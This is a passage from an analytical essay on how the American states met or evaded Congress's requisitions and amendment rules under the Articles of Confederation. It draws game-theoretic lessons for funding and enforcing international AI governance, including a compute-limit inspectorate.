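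The differences between states were large. Connecticut met 85 per cent of its quota on average over the four years, New York 80 and Massachusetts 76. Virginia and Maryland each met 59 per cent, South Carolina 31 and North Carolina 22. Georgia's average of 89 per cent is misleading, because in 1777 it supplied twice its quota of only about 680 men, but by 1780 it was supplying none.

The southern states put men into the war mostly under their own command, so a state with a poor record in the Continental army might still be fighting hard. Knox also counted the militia, part-time soldiers whom each state raised for itself, often for two to six months at a time. Between 1775 and 1780, North Carolina raised 2.4 militiamen for every Continental soldier it supplied, and South Carolina and Georgia each raised 3.3. Connecticut raised about one militiaman for every three Continental soldiers.

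### The old paper money

The states did better at withdrawing the paper money Congress had printed to pay for the war. Congress issued nearly 200 million Continental dollars between 1775 and 1779, and gave each state a quota to collect in taxes and return for burning. By 1790 the states had returned 119.5 million, or 60 per cent, as Grubb (2008) shows in *The Continental Dollar*. Grubb later found in *State Redemption of the Continental Dollar, 1779-1790* (2012) that from 1781 to 1789 the states as a whole stayed well ahead of the schedule Congress had set in 1779.

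The states' return of 119.5 million Continental dollars is the best evidence against the view that they simply disregarded Congress. But the schedule was lenient, giving them until 1797 to return the last of the notes, and complying had become cheap. From March 1780 Congress accepted one silver dollar in place of forty Continental dollars, and by the middle of 1781 the notes were nearly worthless. At the official rate, the notes the states returned were worth about 3 million dollars in silver.

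The states that supplied soldiers were often not the ones that returned the notes, as Grubb's figures show:

| State | Troop quota met, average 1777–80 | Continental dollar quota returned by 1784 |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 67% | 100% |
| Massachusetts | 76% | 100% |
| Rhode Island | 75% | 0% |
| Connecticut | 85% | 0% |
| New York | 80% | 20% |
| New Jersey | 70% | 58% |
| Pennsylvania | 63% | 92% |
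| Delaware | 58% | 100% |
| Maryland | 59% | 0% |
| Virginia | 59% | 20% |
| North Carolina | 22% | 0% |
| South Carolina | 31% | 0% |
| Georgia | 89% | 0% |

Only Massachusetts did well on both money and soldiers, and only the Carolinas did badly on both. Connecticut led the larger states in supplying soldiers but had returned no notes. How well a state complied depended largely on what Congress asked for and how easily the state could provide it, so the states cannot be sorted into those that kept their obligations and those that did not.

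### What changed with peace

Britain and the United States signed the peace treaty in September 1783. From late 1783 until the middle of 1786, the Treasury recorded no returns of Continental dollars from any state. Grubb suggests that returns resumed when the states saw that they would soon have to settle accounts with Congress and wanted credit for the dollars they returned.

Payments in coin continued but slowed. The states had paid 1.33 million dollars by the end of 1783, which is at least about 55,000 dollars a month, assuming the payments took no more than two years. Over the next two and a half years they paid an average of 46,000 a month, or 38,000 without the South Carolina supplies. Dougherty (2000) concludes in *The History of State Compliance* that the states were better able to raise money after the war but less willing to send it to Congress.

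The purpose of the money had also changed. During the war, requisitions paid for an army that was defending the states. By 1786 most of the money was for interest and loan repayments, much of it due in France and the Netherlands. The Board warned of damage to the nation's credit, but the effects of default were slower and less visible to taxpayers than those of losing a battle. French creditors bore much of the cost. The Board estimated that Congress would owe 2.4 million dollars in arrears on its French and Spanish loans by the end of 1788.

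### How AI bodies are paid for

Most bodies that work on AI safety have no quotas to collect. Governments fund their own national AI institutes. Britain, for example, announced £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became its AI Security Institute. The international network of these institutes therefore depends on what each government spends on its own institute, and any member could cut that budget without owing the others anything.

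The UN scientific panel on AI cannot require governments to pay either. It relies on support from the UN Secretariat and on voluntary contributions, so it could lose funding if donors give less or the UN as a whole runs short of money.

The UN's finances work much like requisitions. The General Assembly sets a budget and divides it among the member states, mainly by their capacity to pay, and the UN Charter obliges them to contribute. The United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget and China about 20. A country that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, a penalty the Articles lacked. In January 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments that unpaid dues to the regular budget had reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, more than twice the figure a year earlier. Most member states had paid in full, and the United States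 owed most of the missing money, which shows that a system of assessed dues can run short even when most members comply.

How much unpaid requisitions would matter for an international AI body depends on what the body does. One that only writes standards needs meeting rooms, a small staff and experts, many of whom already draw salaries from universities, companies or governments. Its costs would be far lower than those of Congress in wartime, which had to pay and feed around 30,000 men. The states' payments between 1784 and 1786 just covered Congress's running costs, and a standards body could probably survive if its members paid at a similar rate, though it would have more difficulty getting anyone to follow its standards.

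An inspectorate for a limit on computing power would cost more, and it would need the money on time because it would have to keep trained inspectors and secure equipment ready all year. A creditor whom Congress paid two years late still received his money, but an inspector who arrives at a data centre six months late may find that the training run is over and the chips are being used for something else. The operator's records could show some of what the inspector missed, if the operator had kept them honestly.

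The largest contributors would also be the countries with the most to inspect. On the UN's scale of dues, the United States and China, which hold most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, would provide more than two-fifths of the budget. Either could weaken the inspections by paying late, even if it admitted every inspector. The participating governments could reduce that risk by paying several years' dues in advance, or by charging developers a fee on large data centres and sending the money straight to the inspectorate. Such a fee would resemble the impost, a 5 per cent duty on imports that Congress hoped would end its dependence on requisitions. The impost needed the consent of all thirteen states.

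## Why states paid in some years and not in others

From 1781 the states had the same duty to pay every year under the Articles, and none was ever penalized for defaulting. The law therefore cannot explain why the states paid more during the war than after it, or why one state paid while its neighbour did not. Political scientists and economists have looked at what each state stood to gain by paying, while some historians have asked how much the states could have paid, given how little gold and silver their citizens had. The difference matters to any body without enforcement powers, because a penalty may persuade an unwilling member to comply but cannot help one that is unable to.

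### The return on a dollar

An army that held off the British protected every state, including those that had sent it nothing. Economists call such protection a public good because it benefits all members, whether or not they helped to pay for it. A member that leaves the cost to others is free-riding. *Marginal cost sharing and the Articles of Confederation* (Dougherty and Cain, 1997) uses a simple analysis of public goods to show why rational states would not have shared costs as the Articles intended.

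An invented example shows the reasoning. Thirteen equal states belong to a union, and every dollar that one of them pays to Congress produces B dollars of benefit, which all thirteen share equally. The state that paid may also receive a private benefit of v dollars, such as protection for its own ports. If it considers only its own interests, it pays when

B/13 + v ≥ 1

Suppose B is 5 and v is 0. The state gets back 5/13 of each dollar it pays, or about 38 cents, so it withholds the money, although the union would have gained 5 dollars from it. The other twelve states face the same choice. If all thirteen paid a dollar, each would get back 5 dollars and finish 4 dollars ahead. A state that withheld its dollar while the others paid would finish 4.62 dollars ahead. Whatever the others do, each state does better by withholding, but if they all withhold, none of them gains anything.

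Now suppose an enemy army approaches one of the states, and the soldiers that state pays for will defend its own towns. If v rises to 0.7, the state gets back $1.08 for each dollar it contributes, so it pays. When the enemy leaves, v falls and the state stops paying, although neither its legal duty nor its wealth has changed.

If a state also expects a penalty of f dollars for every dollar it withholds, it pays when B/13 + v + f ≥ 1. With no private benefit, f has to be at least 0.62. The penalty can be smaller than the payment because the state already gets back 38 cents of each dollar it pays. A fine of one dollar for each dollar unpaid would be enough if the state saw a 62 per cent chance that Congress would collect it. Under the Articles, f was close to zero because a state in default risked little more than blame.

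The real states differed in size, and a larger state could expect a larger share of the benefit. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that some groups are "privileged", because at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. Dougherty built on Olson's theory but concluded that typically one state, or none, would contribute. The quotas of 1786 can illustrate why, if we assume that each state's share of the benefit matched its share of the levy. Suppose B, the total benefit to the states from each dollar spent, was 6 dollars. Virginia, with 17.1 per cent, would get back 1.03 dollars for each dollar it paid, but Massachusetts, with 15.0 per cent, would get back only 90 cents, so of the two only Virginia would pay. If B started higher, Virginia would keep paying until the falling benefit of further spending brought its own return down to a dollar. By then every smaller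 state's return would already be below a dollar.

### Private benefits and the nearness of the army

More states paid than this theory predicts. Dougherty (2000), in *State Contributions and Private Interests*, proposes that Congress also produced private benefits, partly by accident, and that these gave states a reason to pay. He tested this by comparing states' contributions with their distance from the Continental army and with the amount of public debt their citizens held. On both measures, states were more likely to fill their quotas when they received a private benefit.

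Joseph Jones, a Virginia delegate to Congress, complained at the time that states exposed to danger "strain every nerve" while those at a distance were "remiss and negligent". Grubb found that Congress divided the cost of the war by population but spent most of the funds where the fighting was. A state near the front could therefore expect the army to protect it and buy from its farmers, while a distant state owed the same rate and received little of either benefit.

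Holdings of public debt also affected a state's incentive to pay. Much of the money Congress requested after the war was for interest owed to American creditors. A state's payment came back to it only if those creditors lived there; otherwise its taxpayers were supporting bondholders in other states.

The states found ways to keep more of this benefit at home. Some ignored Congress's ban on meeting requisitions with their own interest certificates. Others, led by Pennsylvania, gave their citizens state bonds in exchange for federal securities. This made the state a creditor of Congress, and it deducted the interest or principal on those securities from its current requisitions (Financial History, 2015). In the example above, such a payment has a v close to 1, so a state would make it even if it cared nothing for the union. But the payment was only an accounting entry, so Congress could not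 use it to buy food for soldiers or pay a French creditor.

Treating each state as a single actor is also a simplification. Only about 2 per cent of Americans owned bonds less than a decade after the war, according to *Taxation and the Origins of the Constitution* (Williamson 2021), and nine people held more than a third of the federal bonds in Rhode Island. Interest payments therefore went to a few wealthy people, while taxpayers in general bore the cost. Whether a legislature paid could depend on which group had more influence over it.

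Dougherty returned to the question in *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009), using figures on soldiers. The Federalists, who supported the new Constitution, had said that state politicians contributed when the army protected their own state's interests. If so, a state's contributions should have risen when the army was defending that state. Their Anti-Federalist opponents had said that politicians understood their duty to the union and contributed to meet its needs, in which case contributions should have risen with the needs of the whole union, wherever the army was.

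The results favoured the Federalists, "with one important caveat" that the article's abstract does not specify. Self-interest fits the troop figures better than duty does, but duty may still have had some effect.

The southern states are hard to fit into a simple rule that danger made states contribute more. The British took Savannah at the end of 1778 and Charleston in May 1780, yet Georgia was supplying no Continental soldiers by 1780, and the Carolinas had met less than a third of their quotas on average since 1777. An invaded state has more reason to fight but less territory in which to recruit. It may also prefer to raise militia, as the southern states did, because it can keep militia at home.

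Patriotism may also explain why states paid more during the war. John Marshall, later chief justice of the United States, said that the Confederation would never have carried the country through the war without "the enthusiasm of liberty" (quoted in Dougherty 2000, *Conclusion*). The danger and the enthusiasm both faded after 1783, so either could explain the fall in payments. Dougherty's tests are better evidence than this general decline, mainly because they compare states in the same year, when all thirteen were fighting for the same cause but only some had the army nearby.

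Delegates also said that states stopped paying because other states had stopped. Edmund Randolph of Virginia thought every state used the probable delinquency of the others as a "pretext" for not paying. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said some states had paid at first but became as remiss as the rest when they found they were bearing the whole burden. In the example with thirteen equal states, this should not happen, because a state gets back 38 cents of each dollar it pays whether or not the others pay.

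Self-interested states might pay in some years and not in others if the benefit comes only when contributions reach certain levels, an idea that Cain and Dougherty use in their study of requisitions for a national army. Suppose a fort is worth 5 dollars to each state, and Congress can build it only if ten states pay a dollar each. A state that expects exactly nine others to pay can get the fort by adding its dollar, but if it expects only four others to pay, it would lose its dollar and still have no fort. The states might then all pay or all refuse, depending on what they expected of one another, and news of a few defaults could be enough to stop the rest.

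### Whether the requisitions failed at all

The economist Russell Sobel rejects the view that the states were caught in a collective action problem. *In Defense of the Articles of Confederation and the Contribution Mechanism* (Sobel 1999) argues that critics judge the requisitions against full payment, which no American government of the time achieved. Sobel instead compares them with the taxes that states levied on their own citizens and with the first federal taxes under the Constitution. He finds that Congress under the Articles received a larger share of what it asked for than the states or the new federal government did.

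The states had sheriffs and courts that could seize a taxpayer's property, but they collected a smaller share of what they were owed than Congress, which could not force the states to pay. Sobel concludes that state contributions were a better way to fund a central government than direct federal taxes.

Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, replied that the size of the states' contributions needed explaining and was consistent with a badly designed system. Private benefits can lead states to pay substantial amounts without giving the union what it needs. Dougherty also wrote that settling the matter would take evidence on whether Congress supplied too little of the public goods the states shared. A collection rate does not measure that, because it rises when Congress asks for less, as it did for soldiers in 1778, and because a low rate on a large tax can bring in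 more than a high rate on a small one.

There is some evidence of undersupply during the war. *The Mystery of State Contribution* (Dougherty 2000) reports that about 10,000 American soldiers died in camp from starvation, wounds or disease. After the war, the Board of Treasury told North Carolina in a letter (Documenting the American South) that it had reduced the army until the troops could barely guard the public arsenals and the western territories. It had also borrowed again to pay the interest due on Dutch loans, on much worse terms than a punctual debtor could have got. The states thus saved money by withholding it, but jointly owed more as a result. The Board was asking for funds and had reason to exaggerate, but it could hardly have invented the new loan.

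Sobel may well be right that requisitions did better than other taxes of the time, but the union could still have been short of money. His evidence suggests that members of a voluntary system pay something, but it gives less reason to think they pay enough.

Beaulier, Hall and VanMetre (2009) defend the Articles on different grounds. In *The Articles of Confederation Show the Need for Direct Taxation?*, they accept that Congress had difficulty raising money but call this a benefit, because a central government that depends on its members for money cannot easily grow beyond their control. They also apply this argument to the United Nations. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, includes the article among its publications.

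The argument for withholding is strongest where the central body would waste the money. If a dollar produces only 80 cents of benefit for the whole union, B is 0.8 and the states are right to keep it. But self-interested states with no private benefit also withhold when B is 5, because they refuse any spending worth less than 13 dollars to the union per dollar paid. They therefore block much useful spending along with the waste. They may also pay for poor projects that happen to benefit them. If B is 0.5 and the private benefit v is 1, a state pays, although most of the union gets almost nothing.

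The economist Dwight Lee wants the American states to hold all taxing power and fund the federal government. In *Reverse Revenue Sharing* (1994), he accepts that each state under the Articles was tempted to free-ride on the others, but he considers the flaw easy to correct. Any correction would have to increase what a state itself gained by paying or lost by refusing, and the Articles gave Congress little means of doing either.

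### Unwilling or unable

All of this assumes that a state could pay if it wanted to, which the historian Roger Brown gives reasons to doubt in *Redeeming the Republic*. He describes how state governments repeatedly tried to enforce their taxes, met popular resistance and retreated. In his account, the leading supporters of the Constitution were reacting to the states' inability to tax effectively, both for themselves and for Congress.

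Williamson points to economic causes, including a shortage of coin. The British army and the French had brought gold and silver into the country during the war. After independence the coin flowed out again to pay for imports, while Britain and Spain kept American goods out of valuable markets. Prices fell by about half, and land lost two-thirds of its value. Output per person fell by 18 to 30 per cent between 1774 and 1790. Farmers could live on what they grew and barter the rest, sometimes using whiskey as money, but they often had to pay taxes in coin, so even a farmer with good land and a full barn could be unable to pay.

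Massachusetts tried to collect its share of the 3 million dollars that Congress called for in 1785, while some other states refused. It imposed the heaviest direct tax in coin in its history, about a third of it through a poll tax that charged rich and poor men the same amount. An armed uprising followed. Voters then removed nearly three-quarters of the legislature, and the new legislature levied no state taxes in 1787. Legislators elsewhere could see that if they complied in full, they might face an uprising and lose their seats.

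The Massachusetts case is not clear-cut, because the requisition was only part of the burden. The legislature had also chosen to repay the state's own depreciated debts at face value and to start three years early. Williamson attributes these choices to a political system that favoured the wealthy east of the state, where many of the creditors lived. So in the state that tried hardest to pay, the people who stood to gain had a great deal of power, as one would expect from Dougherty's account.

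The shortage of coin also explains less of the shortfall than Williamson implies. According to the Board of Treasury's 1786 circular, in Documenting the American South, the states had to pay 844,808 dollars of the 1785 requisition in coin, or 28 per cent of the 3 million. They could pay the rest in indents. Williamson, however, describes the requisition as mostly payable in coin.

In that circular, the Board was criticizing the laws of states that had complied, at least to the extent of voting taxes. It complained that these laws mixed federal taxes with state ones and relied on direct taxes, whose yield depended on the diligence and honesty of the collectors. The third cause it named was that the laws did not require taxpayers to pay coin and indents in the proportions Congress had set, so any shortfall came out of the coin.

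Suppose a state levies 300 dollars and owes Congress 100 of it in coin. If the law lets taxpayers pay in paper indents first and the state collects only 200 dollars, it may have 200 dollars in indents and no coin. It would then have nominally met two-thirds of its obligation, but Congress would have received nothing it could send abroad.

Mixing the taxes most strongly suggests unwillingness, since it let a legislature meet its own expenses first and leave Congress whatever remained. Poor collection suggests inability more, although a determined state could have hired better collectors or taxed something easier to reach. The rule on coin and paper could reflect either, because a legislature might have relaxed it to spare taxpayers who had no coin or to avoid an argument with those who did. The Board blamed a "want of Exertions" by the states in a letter to John Adams, then the American minister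 in London, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *To John Adams from the Board of Treasury, 7 March 1786*. Its list of causes did not include a lack of money in the country.

The fall in payments after the war fits both explanations, because the danger passed and the coin left the country at about the same time. Four other kinds of evidence are more useful for telling them apart.

One sign of whether a state was unable or unwilling to pay Congress is what it did with the money it raised. Inability is a good explanation if the state collected nothing, but a state that collected money and spent it on its own creditors was at least partly unwilling. Williamson reports that payments on war debts took two-thirds or more of direct tax revenue in nearly every state, so the states were raising money and deciding who would get it. Cain and Dougherty find that the states had enough resources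 to fund a national army in 1786 and 1787 but did not hand them over.

A general shortage of coin should have reduced payments by similar amounts in neighbouring states with similar economies. If their payments differed with the position of the army or with their citizens' holdings of debt, as Dougherty found, then the shortage cannot be the whole explanation.

How states responded when Congress changed the form of payment also matters. *State Redemption of the Continental Dollar, 1779-1790* found that the states withdrew the old Continental dollars ahead of schedule, so they could run a tax system when people could pay in cheap paper money. Payments in indents rose sharply after Congress stopped requiring coin alongside them. This supports the view that states had been unable to pay, because coin was scarce, but also the view that states paid when their own citizens benefited, because the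 indents went to those citizens.

Massachusetts made a real effort to pay by taxing heavily, but it had to stop. This suggests that there was a limit to how much coin legislatures could collect, even if most of them never came near it.

The evidence suggests that unwillingness to pay explains most of the differences between states and much of their preference for paying at home. Inability does more to explain why so little coin reached Congress in 1786, when even a willing legislature would have struggled to raise its full quota. A power to punish states would have reduced unwillingness, but using it against a state whose farmers had no coin could have caused more uprisings.

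### A compute limit as a repeated game

The shortage of coin has no direct counterpart under a compute limit, because a developer needs no extra money to train a smaller model. A government could still be unable to comply if it lacked the laws or staff to control companies on its territory. The incentives are similar to those of a requisition. Every country benefits if the limit makes a disaster less likely, but a country or company that exceeds the limit keeps most of the gain.

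Members of such an agreement would face this choice repeatedly, and each could respond to what the others had done. Game theorists call this a repeated game. Suppose every member receives R = 3 in each period when all keep the limit. A member that secretly exceeds the limit receives T = 5 per period for k periods, until the others find out. They then abandon the limit permanently, and every member receives P = 1 per period.

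Members also value the future less than the present. The discount factor, d, is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period, so a d of 0.9 means that a benefit loses a tenth of its value for each period of delay. Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − d), which is 30 when d is 0.9. Cheating is worth [T(1 − dᵏ) + P × dᵏ]/(1 − d), since the cheat receives T for k periods and P from then on. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

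dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Periods before the others find out (k) | 0.9ᵏ | Value of cheating | Value of restraint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 30 | Restraint |
| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 | 30 | Restraint |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | 30 | Restraint |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | 30 | Cheating |
| 12 | 0.28 | 38.7 | 30 | Cheating |

If a period lasts three months, members keep the limit when they expect the others to discover a breach within eighteen months, and break it when they expect discovery to take twenty-one. No central body punishes anyone in this example, so the only penalty is the loss of the agreement, which deters cheating only if it comes soon enough. Less patient members need faster detection. With d at 0.8, they keep the limit if discovery takes three periods but break it if it takes four.

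A fine can make up for a short delay in discovering a breach, but not for a long one. Suppose a government that cheats must also pay a single fine when the others find out. If discovery takes seven periods, a fine of 2 is enough to make restraint the better choice again. If it takes twelve, the fine has to be about 31, which is more than the whole value of keeping the agreement forever. A government that expected to gain that much by cheating might refuse to pay.

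The American record shows the risk of relying on detection alone. In the earlier example of thirteen equal states, with B at 5 and one payment a year, a state gains 4 dollars a year if all pay, 4.62 if it alone withholds, and nothing if everyone stops. With d at 0.9, the same formula implies that the states should have kept paying even if Congress had taken nineteen years to notice a default. The states defaulted even though the Treasury could usually see a missing payment of coin within months.

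The formula assumes that everyone starts by complying and that one breach ends the arrangement, but neither was true of the requisitions. From the start, many states expected others to default, as Randolph complained, and a state that expects general default has no reason to pay. When one state fell short, some of the others kept paying for a time, so the defaulter lost little. Members of a compute agreement would also need to believe at the outset that the others would comply, and to know how the others would respond to a breach.

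The example also assumes that the parties agree on the danger. A government that thought the risk from unrestrained AI was small might put P at 2.5 instead of 1. The threshold would then rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and with d at 0.9 the others would have to detect a breach within two periods. If the government thought an open race was better for it than the limit, P would be above R and even immediate detection would not be enough. Evidence about the risk could therefore improve compliance as much as better inspection could, by changing what governments expect to lose if the agreement fails.

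Another assumption is that a cheat loses its advantage once it is discovered. The money a state kept by not paying in 1786 did not let it dominate the other twelve. A developer that secretly trained a far more capable model might gain a lead that its rivals could never close. If the developer kept receiving 4 per period after the agreement collapsed, the threshold would be 2, but dᵏ is always below 1. Even discovery right after the first period of cheating would then be too late, so the other parties would have to detect preparations for the training run or stop the run before it finished.

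Some parties may have their own reasons to comply. A government might fear that it could not control a model trained above the limit, or a company might expect an accident to ruin it. If exceeding the limit is worth 2.5 to such a party and keeping to it is worth 3, the party complies even if nobody is watching. Similarly, a state with the Continental army on its border had its own reasons to pay. Such compliance is just as unreliable as that state's payments, because a new government or a safer way to train large models could change those values while the agreement stayed the same.

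## The unanimity rule: how single states blocked amendment and how the rule was overcome

The states could have ended Congress's dependence on requisitions by letting it levy a tax of its own. Congress asked for this power twice, and most states agreed both times. But Article XIII required every state legislature to confirm a change to the Articles, so a single refusal could defeat it. Supporters of a stronger union overcame this rule in 1787 and 1788 by disregarding it.

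### How the two voting rules differed

The nine-state rule applied to Congress's own decisions about war, treaties and money, and it caused trouble mainly when delegates stayed away. Blocking a treaty took five delegations when all thirteen were present, two when ten were present, and one when nine were present.

The peace treaty with Britain almost failed this way. Yonce (2019), in *The Annapolis Convention of 1786*, reports that Congress needed nearly four months to assemble a quorum to ratify it, and that Georgia and New York were still missing when it voted on 14 January 1784. Exactly nine states, the minimum for ratification, had the two delegates each needed to cast a vote that day, so any one of them could have blocked the treaty.

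Suppose each state has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a measure. If all thirteen attend, at least nine will agree 99 per cent of the time. If each state attends only three-quarters of the time, the chance that at least nine will agree falls to 58 per cent. The states could have solved this problem without amending the Articles, by paying more delegates to attend.

The nine-state rule also protected minorities. In August 1786 seven northern states voted to let John Jay, the foreign secretary, give up American use of the lower Mississippi for a period of years in exchange for trade with Spain. Five southern states, whose settlers depended on the river, voted against. A treaty needed nine votes, so the plan failed. In a letter that October, which Yonce quotes, James Madison of Virginia wrote that a majority looking only to its immediate gain could rob the minority, and could likewise sacrifice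 a minority of states.

The unanimity rule let a single state block any amendment to the Articles. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, nine states could start a war or admit a new member to the union, but all thirteen had to approve an amendment letting Congress collect a duty on imported rum.

### Maryland and the western lands

Ratifying the Articles also required every state's consent, and Maryland became the first holdout before they had taken effect. Virginia and several other states claimed land far to the west under their colonial charters, but Maryland had no such claim. Its leaders feared that Virginia would pay its war costs by selling western land and then keep taxes low enough to draw people away from Maryland. They argued that all the states were fighting for this land and should share it.

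This was a serious argument, although some prominent Marylanders also had money in land companies whose western purchases Virginia refused to recognise.

Maryland largely got what it wanted. New York offered to give up its western claims in 1780. Congress then promised to use any land it received for the common benefit and to form new states there, and in January 1781 Virginia offered its claims north of the Ohio River, with conditions. By then British ships were raiding Chesapeake Bay. Maryland had asked the French minister for naval help, and he was urging it to ratify. Maryland's legislature agreed to ratify within weeks of Virginia's offer.

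Maryland's delay lasted nearly two years, but the union gained a claim to a vast common territory. This is the best argument for the unanimity rule, because a small state used the rule to win a settlement that also benefited other states. Under a majority vote, Virginia would have had little reason to concede anything.

### The two import duties

In February 1781, a few weeks before the Articles came into force, Congress asked the states for power to collect a duty of 5 per cent on imports until it had paid the war debt. Congress tried again in 1783. According to *Debt and Democracy* (Larson, 2015), the main difference was that national agents would have collected the first duty, while state agents would have collected the second and passed the money on.

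By the summer of 1782 nearly every state had accepted the first impost, but on 1 November Rhode Island's legislature rejected it. The speaker of its lower house gave Congress three reasons. The duty would fall hardest on states that relied on trade, and Rhode Island was a small state with busy ports and little land to tax. It would bring in collectors who did not answer to the state. And it would give Congress an income with no limit in time or amount, so Congress would no longer depend on the states that had created it.

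The first reason was ordinary legislative self-interest. The others resembled the colonists' complaints about Parliament. Only the year before, Rhode Islanders had still been fighting a distant government that claimed the right to tax their trade.

The pamphleteer Thomas Paine answered a defender of Rhode Island in the *Providence Gazette*. Robert Morris, who ran Congress's finances and was counting on the duty, was paying him to write. The covering note to Paine's *Six Letters to Rhode Island*, dated 27 November 1782, describes the other states as agreed on the duty. By the time the newspaper printed the first letter, on 21 December, Virginia had withdrawn its consent. Its legislature declared that letting anyone else tax Virginians would injure the state's sovereignty and might endanger their liberty.

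*Ratification of the Constitution by the States* correctly names Rhode Island as the only state to reject the first impost, but persuading Rhode Island would not have been enough once Virginia had changed its mind. The longer an amendment waited for its last consent, the more time the other states had to reconsider.

Congress tried to answer these objections in the second impost, which it sent to the states in April 1783. The duty would last twenty-five years, the money could go only to the debt, and the states would appoint the collectors, although Congress could dismiss them. Rhode Island eventually accepted. But New York, which had supported the first impost, became the holdout.

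New York's position had changed because the British army had left its port. Duties on goods landed there paid for much of the state's government and spared heavier land taxes for farmers, who, Yonce notes, dominated the legislature. Merchants also passed part of the cost on to customers in New Jersey and Connecticut, so New York was in effect taxing its neighbours. New Jersey complained of this when it refused to pay its requisition. The federal duty would have given Congress much of this income.

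In May 1786 New York granted the duty, but only on condition that its collectors answered to the state alone and that importers could pay in its own paper money. Congress could not pay French or Dutch creditors with New York paper, and other states had made their grants depend on every state accepting the same terms. Congress asked Governor George Clinton to recall the legislature early. He refused, and in February 1787 the assembly voted down the unconditional version.

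New York did not habitually shirk its duties, as its wartime record in supplying soldiers shows. It was protecting its best source of revenue, and its politicians could reasonably doubt whether a Congress with a permanent income would stop at 5 per cent. The states also failed to grant Congress power over trade. Rhode Island's legislature later told Congress that it had also approved this power, but that its approval had no effect because other states did not pass similar laws.

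### Why one refusal was the likeliest result

A calculation shows how demanding the unanimity rule was. If each state agrees independently with probability p, the chance that all thirteen agree is p¹³. The chance that at least nine agree is the sum of the chances of exactly nine, ten, eleven, twelve and thirteen agreeing.

| Chance that each state agrees | All thirteen agree | At least nine agree |
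|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 90% |
| 90% | 25% | 99% |
| 95% | 51% | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 88% | More than 99.9% |

If each of the thirteen states is 90 per cent likely to consent, the most likely result is twelve consents and one refusal, which happens 37 per cent of the time. A very popular amendment could therefore fail, and its failure would be weak evidence of how the states in general felt. Unanimity is harder to reach in larger bodies. If each of the UN's 193 members were 99 per cent likely to accept a text, all of them would accept it only 14 per cent of the time.

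The states did not decide independently, however, and some influences pushed them toward agreement. Maryland's legislators could see that twelve states had ratified the Articles and that the enemy was exploiting the delay. Both made them more likely to ratify.

Bargaining, however, may make states less likely to consent as an amendment nears unanimous approval. Suppose an amendment is worth 1 million dollars a year to each of the thirteen states, and twelve have accepted it. The twelve stand to lose 12 million a year if the last state refuses, so it can demand nearly that much for its consent, even though it would also gain from the amendment. If two states have yet to agree, each would prefer the other to go first.

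Under a nine-state rule, the ninth state has much less power. If it asks for an extra 2 million, supporters can turn to any of the four other states that have not yet agreed, each of which has a reason to ask for less.

Maryland's conduct fits the bargaining account fairly well. The conduct of Rhode Island and New York fits it only partly, because both had reason to think the impost would leave them worse off. The other states might have compensated New York for its lost duties, but Congress had no money to offer, which was why it wanted the impost.

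### From Annapolis to Article VII

In September 1786 delegates from New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Virginia met at Annapolis to discuss trade between the states. Four other states had chosen delegates who did not arrive in time. Trade conflict between the states was real but smaller than some of the delegates claimed. Yonce finds that state duties fell mainly on British goods, and that the serious quarrels between states were mostly in the north, around New York. The worry that individual states would make their own bargains with European powers was better founded.

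With so few states present, the delegates did not attempt a trade agreement. Alexander Hamilton wrote their report, which called for a convention at Philadelphia the following May to consider the defects of the whole system. Madison had privately favoured smaller steps.

The report followed Article XIII by proposing that Congress agree to whatever the convention produced and that every state legislature then confirm it. Congress also kept to the Articles in February 1787, when it called the convention "for the sole and express purpose" of revising them.

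The Philadelphia Convention broke with Article XIII. Under Article VII of the new Constitution, ratification by nine states was enough to establish it "between the States so ratifying the Same". George Mason of Virginia had argued for nine because people already knew the number from important decisions of Congress. Article VII also gave the decision to specially elected conventions rather than the state legislatures, which stood to lose power. The article did not require the approval of Congress, which forwarded the Constitution to the states without endorsing it.

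Delaware ratified first, in December 1787, and New Hampshire became the ninth state on 21 June 1788. Virginia and New York, without which the union would have been split into separate parts, followed within five weeks. North Carolina and Rhode Island had not yet ratified when the new government began work in 1789.

Article VII worked by changing what happened to a state that refused. Suppose a state values the old union at 4, the new one at 3 and independence on its own at 1. Under Article XIII, its refusal preserves the old union, so it refuses. Under Article VII, once nine others have ratified, the old union is finished and the state has to choose between 3 and 1, so it joins even though its opinion of the Constitution has not changed. Opponents held a large majority in New York's convention when it met, and the convention was still sitting when news came that New Hampshire and Virginia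 had ratified.

### Whether this was lawful

Under the Articles, nine states could not lawfully dissolve the union for the other four. Article XIII required the states to observe the Articles "inviolably" and described the union as perpetual (*The Articles of Confederation, Article XIII*, The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution, 2024).

In *The Federalist 43*, Madison gave two defences of replacing the Articles without unanimous consent. The first was that a people may do what is necessary to preserve itself, whatever an earlier document provides. The second was that if the Articles were a treaty between states, a breach by one party released the others, and there had been many breaches. In *The Federalist 40*, he had also complained that it was absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve, recalling that a majority in a state with one-sixtieth of the American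 people had already blocked a measure the other twelve supported.

The argument from breach is very broad. Almost every state had defaulted on a requisition, so by its logic any of them could have left the union at almost any time. If the parties to an AI treaty accepted the same principle, the first minor lapse by any government would release all the others from the treaty. The argument from necessity is better, but it depends on how bad conditions were, and the states that disagreed about that were the ones that lost their veto.

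Rhode Island's legislature made the opposite case in a letter to Congress dated 15 September 1787, two days before the delegates in Philadelphia signed the Constitution. The letter, *Rhode Island's Reasons for Refusal to Appoint Delegates*, quotes Article XIII in full. The legislature said it had no right to appoint delegates who would alter a constitution, because only the people could do that. It added that the state's voters chose even its delegates to Congress. It also feared "dissolving a compact", which it expected to bring common ruin.

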